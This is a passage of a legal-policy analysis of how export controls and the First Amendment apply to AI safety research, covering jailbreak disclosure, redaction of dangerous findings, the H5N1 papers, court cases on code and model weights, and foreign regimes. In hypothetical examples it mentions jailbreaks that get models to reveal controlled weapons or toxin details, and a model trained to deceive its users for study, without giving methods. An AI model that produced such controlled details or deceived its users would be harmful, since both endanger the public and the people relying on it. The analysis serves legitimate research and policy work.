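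Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have historically fared much worse than controls on physical goods. The intrusion software rules are a good example, but they also show that governments can repair a control without abandoning it. The exclusions in those rules work because they depend on why someone is sharing the information and whether the recipient can fix the problem, so a researcher who meets the definition doesn't have to ask for permission.

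Reporting a jailbreak to an AI developer is much like reporting a software flaw to the company that makes the software. The current exclusions for vulnerability disclosure may already protect people who use an AI model to find a flaw in ordinary software and report it to a foreign company. But they apply only to the entries about intrusion software, so they wouldn't cover a jailbreak report that contained an unpublished method for producing a toxin.

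Extending them to biology unchanged would be risky. Instructions for exploiting a flaw lose most of their value once the manufacturer has fixed it and its customers have installed the update, but instructions for producing a toxin are just as dangerous after an AI developer has fixed its model. A biological safe harbor would therefore need stronger checks on who receives the information, which makes the screening and audits Bloomfield and colleagues propose reasonable conditions.

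BIS's rule came nearly eight years after the 2013 controls, partly because the United States first had to persuade the other Wassenaar members to change the list. A safe harbor for AI evaluators could take much less time. The Australia Group leaves licensing decisions to each government, so BIS could create an exception for safety testing without waiting for an international agreement, and the State Department could amend the ITAR separately.

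## Does reviewing or redacting a finding for danger cost it the exemption?

Researchers who find something dangerous often want to publish most of it and share the worst details only with people who can use them safely. Under the EAR, this can be harder than publishing everything, because they may need a license to show a foreign colleague a controlled detail they withheld.

Instructions for making a controlled toxin would fall outside the EAR if a journal published them, but not if they stayed unpublished. In *Bird Flu Research Flies Into Export Laws, Crashes, Then Burns* (Export Law Blog, 2012), Clif Burns asked whether sensitive material could really become fundamental research simply because someone published it. BIS's current rules have the same effect for most unclassified technology, since publishing it takes it outside the EAR.

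### Who decides what to leave out

The wording of section 734.8 suggests that cutting one paragraph from a paper removes the exemption only from that paragraph. When researchers decide to restrict technology, BIS applies the EAR to "such" technology, and it counts results as intended for publication "to the extent that" the researchers are free to publish them.

The words "to the extent that" would have very little effect if one restriction always ended the exemption for everything. A stricter reading is still possible, because the definition of fundamental research depends on whether the researchers have accepted restrictions on the research as a whole.

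Whether a project keeps the exemption depends on who can restrict its results. Suppose an AI developer pays a university team to attack its model and gives the team confidential details of its safeguards. The developer can check the draft for those details. But if the contract also lets the developer remove a jailbreak that the team discovered, the team has accepted a restriction, even if the developer never uses that power. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* lists a sponsor's right to approve publication among the terms that can make a project lose the exemption.

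If the team decides on its own to leave out the jailbreak, its other results stay exempt. The jailbreak becomes subject to the EAR if it counts as technology, though the team won't necessarily need a license to share it. The rule that lets authors send manuscripts to foreign reviewers doesn't cover the jailbreak, because that rule applies only to material the authors intend to make public. Foreign reviewers may therefore have to judge the paper without its most important evidence.

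Delaying a finding is safer than omitting it permanently. If the team plans to publish the jailbreak once the developer has fixed the model, it still intends to publish, so the delay alone doesn't end the exemption. But if the team signs a promise to wait 90 days, it has probably accepted a restriction for those 90 days.

A government request to withhold something is not a restriction unless the researchers agree to it. They can refuse and publish. If they agree, the effect is the same as if they had redacted the paper themselves. The work's status before they decide is less clear, because the rule on voluntary government review exempts work "when" the researchers release it. A cautious laboratory would treat any listed technology in the draft as controlled until the review ended.

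A federal grant can give the agency the right to refuse publication, which makes a request to redact a finding binding and suspends the exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* warned in 2013 that universities might fear losing the exemption if the government reviewed their papers for danger.

A review board that can block papers causes the most difficulty. Suppose several AI companies set up such a board and agree to obey it. Their researchers are not free to publish anything until the board approves it, so even a result the board later clears could be subject to the EAR while it waits. The board's public safety purpose doesn't remove the problem, because although the definition of fundamental research mentions only proprietary and national security restrictions, the test for intent to publish requires freedom from restrictions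 of any kind. An advisory board would avoid the problem because the researchers would keep the final decision.

BIS doesn't limit why federal agencies and federally funded research centers may review their scientists' findings. A federal laboratory could therefore probably have a board with binding authority screen its AI findings for danger without losing the exemption, but a private laboratory running the same tests could not.

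A company's own publication committee is harder to classify. If control begins only when the company decides to restrict a result, the exemption should still apply while the committee is reading the paper. But an employee who needs the committee's permission isn't entirely free to publish. The first reading makes more sense, since nearly all companies require approval for their employees' papers and BIS clearly meant companies to be able to use the exemption.

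### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists found that partly withholding research can cause a lot of trouble. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams to study how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between people. H5N1 spreads easily among birds but rarely between people. It often kills the people it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service.

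Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each team produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human transmission. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*, so both manuscripts had to cross a border.

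The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the papers were safe to publish. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions but omitting the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to find a secure way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed to try, and both teams reluctantly accepted the plan.

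The bird flu researchers lost the exemption when they agreed to withhold details from publication, according to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), and American and Dutch export controls then applied to those details. When the NSABB met again in March 2012, officials had to get licenses from both governments so that the foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised papers. The experts got paper copies and had to hand them back.

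The sharing plan had other problems too. Officials would have had to decide who qualified for the details, who would store them and how to stop recipients from passing them on. Countries had agreed in 2011 to share flu virus samples in return for the benefits of research on them, and some might have stopped sharing if American officials kept the results from their scientists. In February a WHO meeting recommended publishing both papers in full.

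The NSABB then reversed itself. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after further changes. The majority thought neither revised paper would enable misuse in the near term, and that the findings might help health officials track the virus. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research.

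Export control was probably one of several reasons for the reversal. Board member Michael Imperiale said officials had told the board that legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the details with only some people. Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the government "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for sharing the details and no agency would take on the job. The board's official reasons relied more on new information about the viruses, and the board never said how much each factor mattered. Members on both sides of the vote agreed there was still a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings selectively.

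### The Dutch license and the two rulings

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, but Fouchier's was still held up in the Netherlands, where the government insisted that he needed an export license to send it to *Science*. The Dutch health minister had told parliament in March that sending the details outside the European Union required a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*.

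Burns reported the Dutch argument that a later decision to publish could not undo the earlier decision to restrict the research. The timing mattered to the Dutch government because, as Fouchier explained, *Science* would have a constitutional right to publish the paper once he formally submitted it. BIS takes the opposite view in its current rules, that a later decision to publish can undo an earlier decision to restrict.

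Fouchier first refused to apply for an export license, saying he was convinced he didn't need one. The maximum penalty for exporting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. After the government held a meeting of scientists and security experts in The Hague, he applied under protest, and the government approved the export on April 27. *Science* then published the paper. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time in Europe that scientists needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

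Erasmus challenged the requirement itself in court. Its lawyer argued that the methods were already public and that the work was basic scientific research, which EU rules exempted. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that Fouchier's team had gone beyond known methods by identifying which genetic changes mattered. It also held that the research wasn't basic, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic. The court read the exemptions narrowly because it considered preventing the spread of weapons the priority of the EU rules.

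That ruling meant similar Dutch studies would need a permit before publication, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, wrote in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that sending a paper to a Dutch journal is not formally an export, even though readers around the world may see it within minutes. As far as he knew, neither this ruling nor the later appeal addressed whether such a paper needs a license.

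In June 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the Haarlem ruling on procedural grounds. The lower court should not have decided the case, because Fouchier had received his permit and no longer had a legal interest in it. The appeal judges did not say whether the research was basic or whether the government was entitled to require a license.

The only ruling on the merits in the Dutch government's favor no longer stands, so the government overstated the result when it believed the litigation had vindicated its approach. But Fouchier did not win on the merits either, and van der Bruggen said people generally assumed the same licensing rules still applied. A scientist who wants to challenge those rules would have to sue before applying for a license or after being refused one. Most scientists simply want to publish their paper, so they have a strong reason to accept a license if offered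 one, and accepting it ends the case.

### A safety report in two versions

AI safety researchers can face the same choice when they release one version of a finding to the public and another to selected readers. Suppose an American nonprofit discovers a jailbreak that works on several AI models. The jailbreak gets one model to explain an unpublished step in making a type of carbon fiber that is on the Commerce Control List because it is useful for missiles. The nonprofit publishes the test scores, a general description of the weakness and advice for developers. It puts the rest in a restricted annex for a government AI institute in London, a researcher in Brazil and engineers at the companies that made the models.

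The public report is not subject to the EAR, but the annex is. The wording of the jailbreak in the annex doesn't explain how to make carbon fiber, so it is probably not on the control list, and the nonprofit could normally send it to London and Brazil without a license. The annex also contains the model's answer, which describes how to produce a listed material, so the nonprofit may need a license to send that answer to either place or to show it to a foreign engineer in California.

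The nonprofit should therefore split the annex in two. All the developers need the jailbreak to fix their models, but only a few specialists need the carbon fiber instructions, to check whether they are correct. The nonprofit could also publish the jailbreak after the developers have fixed their models, but it would still have to keep the instructions restricted.

### Full disclosure, silence or a license

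Critics worry that these rules reward people who publish everything without considering the danger. Two export lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, told a National Academies committee on handling dangerous biology research that stricter export rules might encourage researchers to avoid security reviews and rely on the exemptions for public information, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). A researcher who asks for advice and agrees to remove a page may face a licensing problem that posting the full paper would have avoided.

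Journals can also limit the options for restricting a finding. *Nature* decided in 2012 that it would not redact key findings or give them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, told the committee that redaction makes it harder for other scientists to test and build on the work. He also doubted that a university could keep restricted information confidential.

The other easy choice is not to publish. A company doesn't need an export license to show a dangerous finding only to its American staff, and it may have commercial reasons to keep quiet anyway. For AI developers, withholding findings is probably a bigger risk than publishing recklessly. The controls don't stop an American employee from misusing the finding, but they can keep a foreign scientist from helping to fix the problem.

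Elisa Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, gave the same committee a more favorable view of licensing. She pointed out that requiring a license is different from refusing one, and that the application process gives officials an orderly, legal way to decide who should see the withheld details. She expected such cases to be rare, since the government had asked the NSABB to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade. Partial publication had also worked before, when the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new botulinum toxin after the authors agreed to leave out its genetic sequence.

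The H5N1 case gives this reply some support. The foreign experts got licenses to read the drafts, and Fouchier got his within days of the meeting in The Hague. But ministers and senior officials were following both papers closely, and an ordinary applicant can't count on that attention.

Enemark proposes a permit for "targeted export", which would let authors send their complete findings to a list of named people. He would rather limit the readers than the content, because scientists need the methods to build on the work. A serious weakness of his plan is that the findings would also go to diplomats from every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, to avoid suspicion that a government was hiding weapons research. Nearly every country is a member, so this would come close to publishing the findings. Without that step, the permit would resemble an ordinary license for several named recipients,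 which US agencies can already issue.

Harris's point about rarity is less convincing for AI. Developers test each major model for dangerous abilities, so restricted annexes could become routine. A long-term license would help a laboratory with regular foreign partners, but not a small team that finds a jailbreak on Friday and needs to send controlled details to a Brazilian developer on Monday. An exception like the one for reporting software flaws would serve that team better.

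## Can the US government lawfully require a license to publish?

BIS rules let researchers publish most AI findings without a license, but BIS could change those rules. It already controls some published encryption software and computer files for making guns, and it could try to do the same with model weights or even research papers. The legality of such a rule would depend on the First Amendment and on the limits Congress has put on export controls.

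No US court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Under existing case law, courts would probably strike down a general license requirement for papers, but they could uphold one for weights if the government designed it carefully.

### Bans before publication

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that forbids publication in advance. A license requirement counts as one because publishing without the license is illegal even if the material is harmless. Courts more easily accept punishment after publication, such as making a newspaper pay for a libel it has printed.

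A jury can read published material and consider what harm it did, but the public doesn't know what it is missing when material hasn't been published. An official is also more likely to get into trouble for approving something dangerous than for refusing something useful, and a censor can do a lot of damage just by taking too long to decide.

The Supreme Court has never banned prior restraints completely. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. But in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers often treat those words as the test.

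### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has persuaded a judge to stop a technical publication at least once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and worked out the design from public sources and interviews. When the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the material for accuracy, the government sued.

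In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing a magazine article. He reasoned that the article contained technical information about a weapon, while the Pentagon Papers were history, and that the Atomic Energy Act specifically let the government ask for an injunction. He also thought that wrongly allowing the article, which could lead to nuclear war, would be a worse mistake than harming free speech by wrongly stopping it.

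The injunction lasted about six months. A newspaper in Madison then published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The decision is therefore a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and binds no other court.

An administration that wanted to stop an AI paper would still cite it. The argument would be strongest for a paper with complete, working instructions for a weapon that could kill huge numbers of people, and weak for one reporting that a model can give such instructions. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, doubts that speculative risks from AI, even existential ones, would justify a restraint without hard evidence.

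### The Justice Department's advice

In May 1978 John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised the White House that the ITAR's licensing of private researchers' work on cryptography was unconstitutional. The rules lacked clear standards for refusing a license and gave applicants no prompt hearing before a judge.

In July 1981 his successor, Theodore Olson, reviewed a State Department draft on technical data. He thought the government could require a license when a company helps a foreign business make weapons. But he concluded that it could not constitutionally require one from people who publish data and have no connection to a foreign business, even if they know that someone may take the data abroad and use it to make arms.

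Courts don't have to follow these opinions, but Olson's distinction helps explain why an engineer may need a license to send a finding to one colleague in Beijing and not to publish it. Requiring a license only for the first makes little sense as a way of reducing danger, since the colleague can read the published version, but it makes more sense as constitutional law, because sending the finding to one recipient can be part of a deal, while publishing it is speech to the public. The distinction is also a good reason to doubt the legality of the prepublication approval rule that the State Department proposed in 2015.

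### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, encryption researchers took the same question to court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or the paper describing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

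Bernstein won in a federal trial court. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards.

That opinion has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but never held the rehearing, because the government had meanwhile relaxed its encryption rules. Judges and lawyers still cite it for its reasoning.

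*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is precedent in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also controls what computers do, the court applied "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a rule to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test.

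A year later, the Second Circuit in New York showed that the government can sometimes ban posting code under that test, even when the code counts as speech. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* concerned a website that posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court treated the code as speech but upheld the ban on posting it, because Congress had targeted the program's function rather than the information it conveyed.

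### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, has spent over a decade in litigation over files for 3D-printed guns. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files off the internet while officials decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR. The company sued in 2015 and asked for an injunction so that it could publish during the case. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused in 2016. It held that the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the company, partly because nobody could recall the files once they were online. The court did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment.

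The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but several states sued to block publication. BIS later wrote its rule specifically for gun files.

New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute files for printing guns to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is protected speech. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected that argument. Judge Krause (2026) wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

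Under Krause's approach, a judge considers what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates. The company lost because its complaint explained none of this. It had described the files only in general terms and turned down a chance to add details. The court therefore never decided whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey had imposed a prior restraint.

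Under the ruling, someone in the Third Circuit who wants to publish code must first show that it is expressive. Otherwise, the government doesn't have to justify the restriction under the First Amendment. In *Junger*, by contrast, the court assumed that source code was speech and considered its function afterwards.

According to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the decision, arguing that it conflicts with rulings in other circuits. The justices asked New Jersey for a response, which the state filed on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet decided whether to take the case. If it does, its ruling could matter more for model weights than any decision since *Junger*.

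### Papers and source code

A paper about AI is ordinary speech, whether its author is a professor or a company. If BIS required a license for papers on certain dangerous subjects, officials would have to read each paper to apply the rule. Courts call such a rule a content-based restriction and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Courts would also distrust the license requirement as a prior restraint.

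The government's best precedent would be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even training in peaceful dispute resolution, and didn't require proof that an attack was imminent. But the ban covered only work done for those groups or in coordination with them, so people remained free to speak independently. The case is therefore much better authority for stopping a researcher from advising a foreign weapons program than for stopping the same researcher from publishing.

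Source code published alongside a paper is nearly as safe if it is meant for other researchers to read. A script that shows exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards communicates a method and lets readers check the result. If a company sold the same script to customers who only wanted to break into models, a judge using Krause's approach might treat it as a tool. Krause points out that laws against distributing computer viruses don't automatically violate the First Amendment.

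### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that distributing model weights is generally not speech, because people don't use weights to express ideas to each other. He compares a few lines of source code, which any Python programmer could quickly understand, with the list of numbers that makes up a model. Even an expert would learn nothing from reading the numbers, which a computer uses as instructions.

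He also borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr to answer the claim that weights convey information about the model. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover nearly every object that someone could learn from.

Mark largely agrees about weights and compares them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but he thinks the human-written code for training and running a model is probably protected. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat distributing weights as conduct. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that an automated training process, not a human, produces the weights.

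On the other side, another Lawfare article argues that language models differ from other software because they are models of expressive activity. On this view, the models themselves are arguably "pure speech", and restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) focuses on what developers put into a model. Anthropic writes a "constitution" describing the values it wants its Claude models to have and uses it in training, so the model could be seen as the company's own expression.

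The fact that nobody reads weights is not a strong reason to deny them protection, because nobody reads the numbers in a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment clearly protects photographs. A better argument against protecting weights is that a photograph file always produces the picture its maker chose, while a model produces an enormous range of answers that no one chose. This also answers much of Özden's argument. A developer may well express its values through a model's character, but the government would be restricting the weights because the model can write attack code, which is not one of the values in the model's constitution.

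Researchers sometimes share weights to communicate something. Suppose a university team trains a small model to deceive its users and publishes the weights so others can check how the deception works. Specialists would analyze the weights with software instead of reading them, but the release would still be part of a scientific exchange. Under Krause's approach, the team would have a much better claim than a company that posts weights so customers can run its product. Rozenshtein also allows a few exceptions, such as for someone who distributes weights to protest AI regulation.

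Most releases of large models probably fall outside the First Amendment in the Third Circuit, though this is less certain elsewhere. Even if a court decided that weights were speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule based on what a model can do, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program. A rule based on the amount of training computation, like BIS's former one, would be easier to defend than one based on a model's answers, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

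Rozenshtein and Mark differ more about what lawmakers should do. Rozenshtein sees no reason to presume that distributing weights is protected. Mark would have policymakers assume strong protection when they write a law, to avoid losing in court later. Vagle wants any licensing system for weights to include First Amendment safeguards whether or not weights are speech. Mark and Vagle have the better approach, since clear standards and access to a judge would be worth having even if weights were not protected. But if a judge had to rule within days, the government might not have time to finish testing a model, and a mistaken release would be permanent.

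### Access to a running model

Access to a chatbot looks more like speech than model weights do, because the user receives words. The courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects those words. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes one of the first judges to consider the question, who complained that the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. Salib, a law professor, argues that such words aren't speech, because no one communicates anything when a model produces them.

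A free-speech claim based on users' rights is stronger than one based on the rights of the model or its developer. Users write their own prompts, use the answers in their own work, and have a right to receive information. Rozenshtein similarly argues that the government can't ban the sale of a video game just because its machine code isn't speech. A restriction on access or weights might violate users' rights in the same way if it stopped them from using a model.

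The user's location also matters. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a company in Brazil could not rely on them, though a Canadian engineer living in California generally could. An American who lost access because of a rule about foreigners, as happened in June 2026, could also sue, although the government would reply that it never ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans.

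### What Congress has ruled out

A publisher may be able to defeat a license requirement without relying on the Constitution. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions, does not let the president restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". This limit, known as the Berman Amendment, covers publications, films, artworks and news feeds in any format. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

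Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the EAR lack, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 appears to incorporate it by reference. Section 4813(b) of title 50 of the U.S. Code bars officials from using the act to control items that IEEPA protects, with an exception for humanitarian donations and similar matters. If that reading is right, BIS could not require a license for an ordinary safety paper even if it repealed its own exemption for published information.

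The Berman Amendment has its own exception for information controlled under certain national security and nonproliferation provisions of the old Export Administration Act. Congress repealed most of that act in 2018, so it is unclear how much the exception now covers. A court could easily read the exception to include detailed instructions for producing a listed toxin, and perhaps the weights of a very capable model.

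Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June letter, argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Harvard Law Review calls this claim arguable. One difficulty is that the Treasury applies the protection to material that already exists, while a chatbot writes each answer after the user asks. A published collection of transcripts would fit the protection better than live access to the model.

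Congress has also made export decisions hard to challenge. The 2018 act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to sue an agency for acting unreasonably or skipping a required step. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit relied on this exemption and a similar limit for the ITAR when it refused to let states block the transfer of gun files to BIS's control. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute, but it generally can't win just by showing that a decision was unwise or badly explained.

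### What a lawful license would need

The Supreme Court set out the main requirements for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The official must decide quickly, the applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge, and the government must go to court and prove that the material is unprotected. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a license just because they dislike the speaker. A licensing rule that doesn't depend on content needs fewer safeguards, but it still needs standards that a court can check.

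BIS's ordinary licensing process is adequate for machine tools, but it doesn't meet these requirements for licensing papers. Officials must normally resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. The *Bernstein* panel objected that the process set no deadline after a referral, set no firm deadline for an internal appeal and allowed no judicial review of a refusal. The process is still much the same.

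BIS's former control on model weights was somewhat clearer, because developers could count their training operations. It also presumed that BIS would refuse most licenses, which would have been a serious problem if weights were speech. But the control exempted published weights, so no one needed permission to publish them, and BIS avoided the hardest constitutional question.

An is-informed letter would fail nearly every part of the *Freedman* test if the government used it to stop a publication. The June letter named two models without giving criteria other developers could apply, took effect within hours, and provided no hearing before a judge. These defects matter less if using a model isn't protected speech, as the government would probably have argued. A similar letter barring a laboratory from publishing a paper would be very unlikely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

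Informal pressure is harder to challenge because there may be no order for a judge to review. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticizes the White House for intervening in the release of Mythos without specific legal authority or concrete thresholds. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten private companies into suppressing speech. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue.

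AI companies can win First Amendment claims against the government, as Anthropic did against the Department of War in the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026). That dispute was not about an export license, but it shows that a judge won't necessarily defer to the government just because it invokes national security.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people worried about advanced AI would go further than licensing and make dangerous research secret by law. Their model is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons designs as "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they exist.

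An AI version of the born secret rule would fill a gap in the classification system, which generally can't cover a company's own findings. It would also fit NSDD-189's preference for classification over looser controls. But it would need a new statute, and Mark thinks enforcing it could lead to classic prior restraints. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety nonprofit that published his paper, presents the paper as a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise. His conclusion is still sound, since *Progressive* is the only case he finds in which a court directly addressed the born secret rule, and no higher court has endorsed it.

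The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it seems. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the government controlled nearly all the relevant American research, and few people outside it could have built a bomb. AI research is spread across companies and universities in many countries, and the same method may improve both a medical model and a dangerous one. A law broad enough to cover every route to a dangerous AI would restrict a large part of computer science, while a narrower law would probably miss the next important method.

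Enforcement could also spread the secret. By suing *The Progressive*, the government told the world that Morland's article was worth suppressing. In a criminal trial, prosecutors may have to confirm or disclose sensitive information to prove their case. Secrecy could also hinder safety research, because if a flaw in one company's model were born secret, that company might not be allowed to warn its competitors that their models had the same flaw.

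The government can keep some findings secret more easily by getting people to agree in advance. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review and made him give up his profits, even though the government did not claim that his book contained classified information. An AI company that accepts classified test results from a government agency could be bound by similar terms, and its employees might then need approval before publishing related work. A researcher who reached the same finding independently would not have agreed to those terms.

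## How do other countries' export laws treat published research?

Researchers in Delft or Hangzhou have to rely on the exemptions in local export law because the First Amendment doesn't protect them. European, British and Chinese rules, like American ones, mostly don't restrict information once it is public. They are stricter than the EAR about unpublished research, and sometimes about the act of publishing it.

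### The Wassenaar notes

Most of these exemptions come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that amended its controls on intrusion software in 2017. It has 42 members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Russia and nearly every EU country, but not China. Members agree by consensus on lists of military and dual-use items, and each government writes the lists into its own law. The arrangement isn't a treaty and can't enforce anything.

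The General Technology Note, at the front of the dual-use list, exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. "In the public domain" means almost the same as BIS's "published", and copyrighted material can meet both definitions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's category of "basic scientific research" is narrower than the US category of "fundamental research." It covers experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective." BIS considers whether researchers will share their results, rather than why they did the work.

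Wassenaar's test could cover a study of why neural networks memorize their training data, but probably not a study of how to stop a model from explaining toxin production. The second study has a practical aim, as much AI safety research does, and planning to publish it in full wouldn't change that. The test is broader in one respect, since a scientist could keep a purely theoretical result secret and still qualify. The definition doesn't exclude companies, but they usually do research with a product in mind.

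A separate note for software exempts programs in the public domain and many sold to the public in shops, but it has no exemption for basic research. An unpublished paper can therefore be exempt while the code behind it is not. BIS closed this gap in its own rules in 2016.

Wassenaar also applies the exemptions for public information and basic research to technology on its military list. As written, this is broader than the ITAR, which limit their research exemption to American universities. ECCN 4E091, a control on model weights, was an American measure, and Wassenaar does not appear to have adopted any such control.

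### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 applies directly in every member state, though national authorities issue the licenses and interpret the terms. Its list of controlled items reproduces Wassenaar's notes and adds a similar one for nuclear technology.

Under the regulation, a researcher exports technology by emailing it to someone outside the EU or making it available to them online. The regulation has no general deemed export rule, so an engineer in Delft can usually explain a controlled process to a Chinese colleague in the next office, but the colleague may need a license to take the notes home to China. A separate rule covers technical help to visitors when it relates to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and it also exempts public information and basic research.

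The European Commission's 2021 guidance for research organizations suggests using technology readiness levels to help judge whether work is basic research. This nine-step scale runs from observing a basic principle to operating a finished system, and research near the bottom is more likely to qualify. The scale is a sensible guide for a new sensor but fits AI evaluations badly, because testers may be investigating a poorly understood behavior, which looks like basic science, in a product that millions of people already use.

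The public domain exemption is also limited to technology that is already public, so it doesn't cover a manuscript awaiting publication. If a paper contains listed technology and isn't basic research, researchers may need a license to submit it to a foreign journal, as the Dutch government insisted in the H5N1 case. The problem is rare in AI because most AI papers contain no listed technology. It would arise mainly with the dangerous details that safety researchers have most reason to handle carefully.

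Britain left the EU before the 2021 regulation took effect, so Great Britain still uses a version of the older EU rules, with the same notes. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Britain also has a protection that the EU regulation lacks. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not use orders under the act to restrict ordinary scientific communication or the publication of information unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than needed.

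That is the closest British equivalent to the First Amendment argument, but it is much weaker. The minister who wants the restriction decides whether it is necessary. The section also limits only orders made under that act, not the dual-use rules Britain inherited from the EU.

### China's two systems

China controls technology through two overlapping systems. One, under the Export Control Law of 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, along with related technical data. It applies when someone sends a controlled item abroad and when a Chinese person or organization provides one to a foreign person or organization.

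The older system is a catalogue of technologies that the commerce and science ministries maintain under China's foreign trade law. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a license. The rest can be traded freely. In 2020, while the US government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, the ministries added algorithms that recommend content based on users' data, so the owner needed Beijing's permission to sell them.

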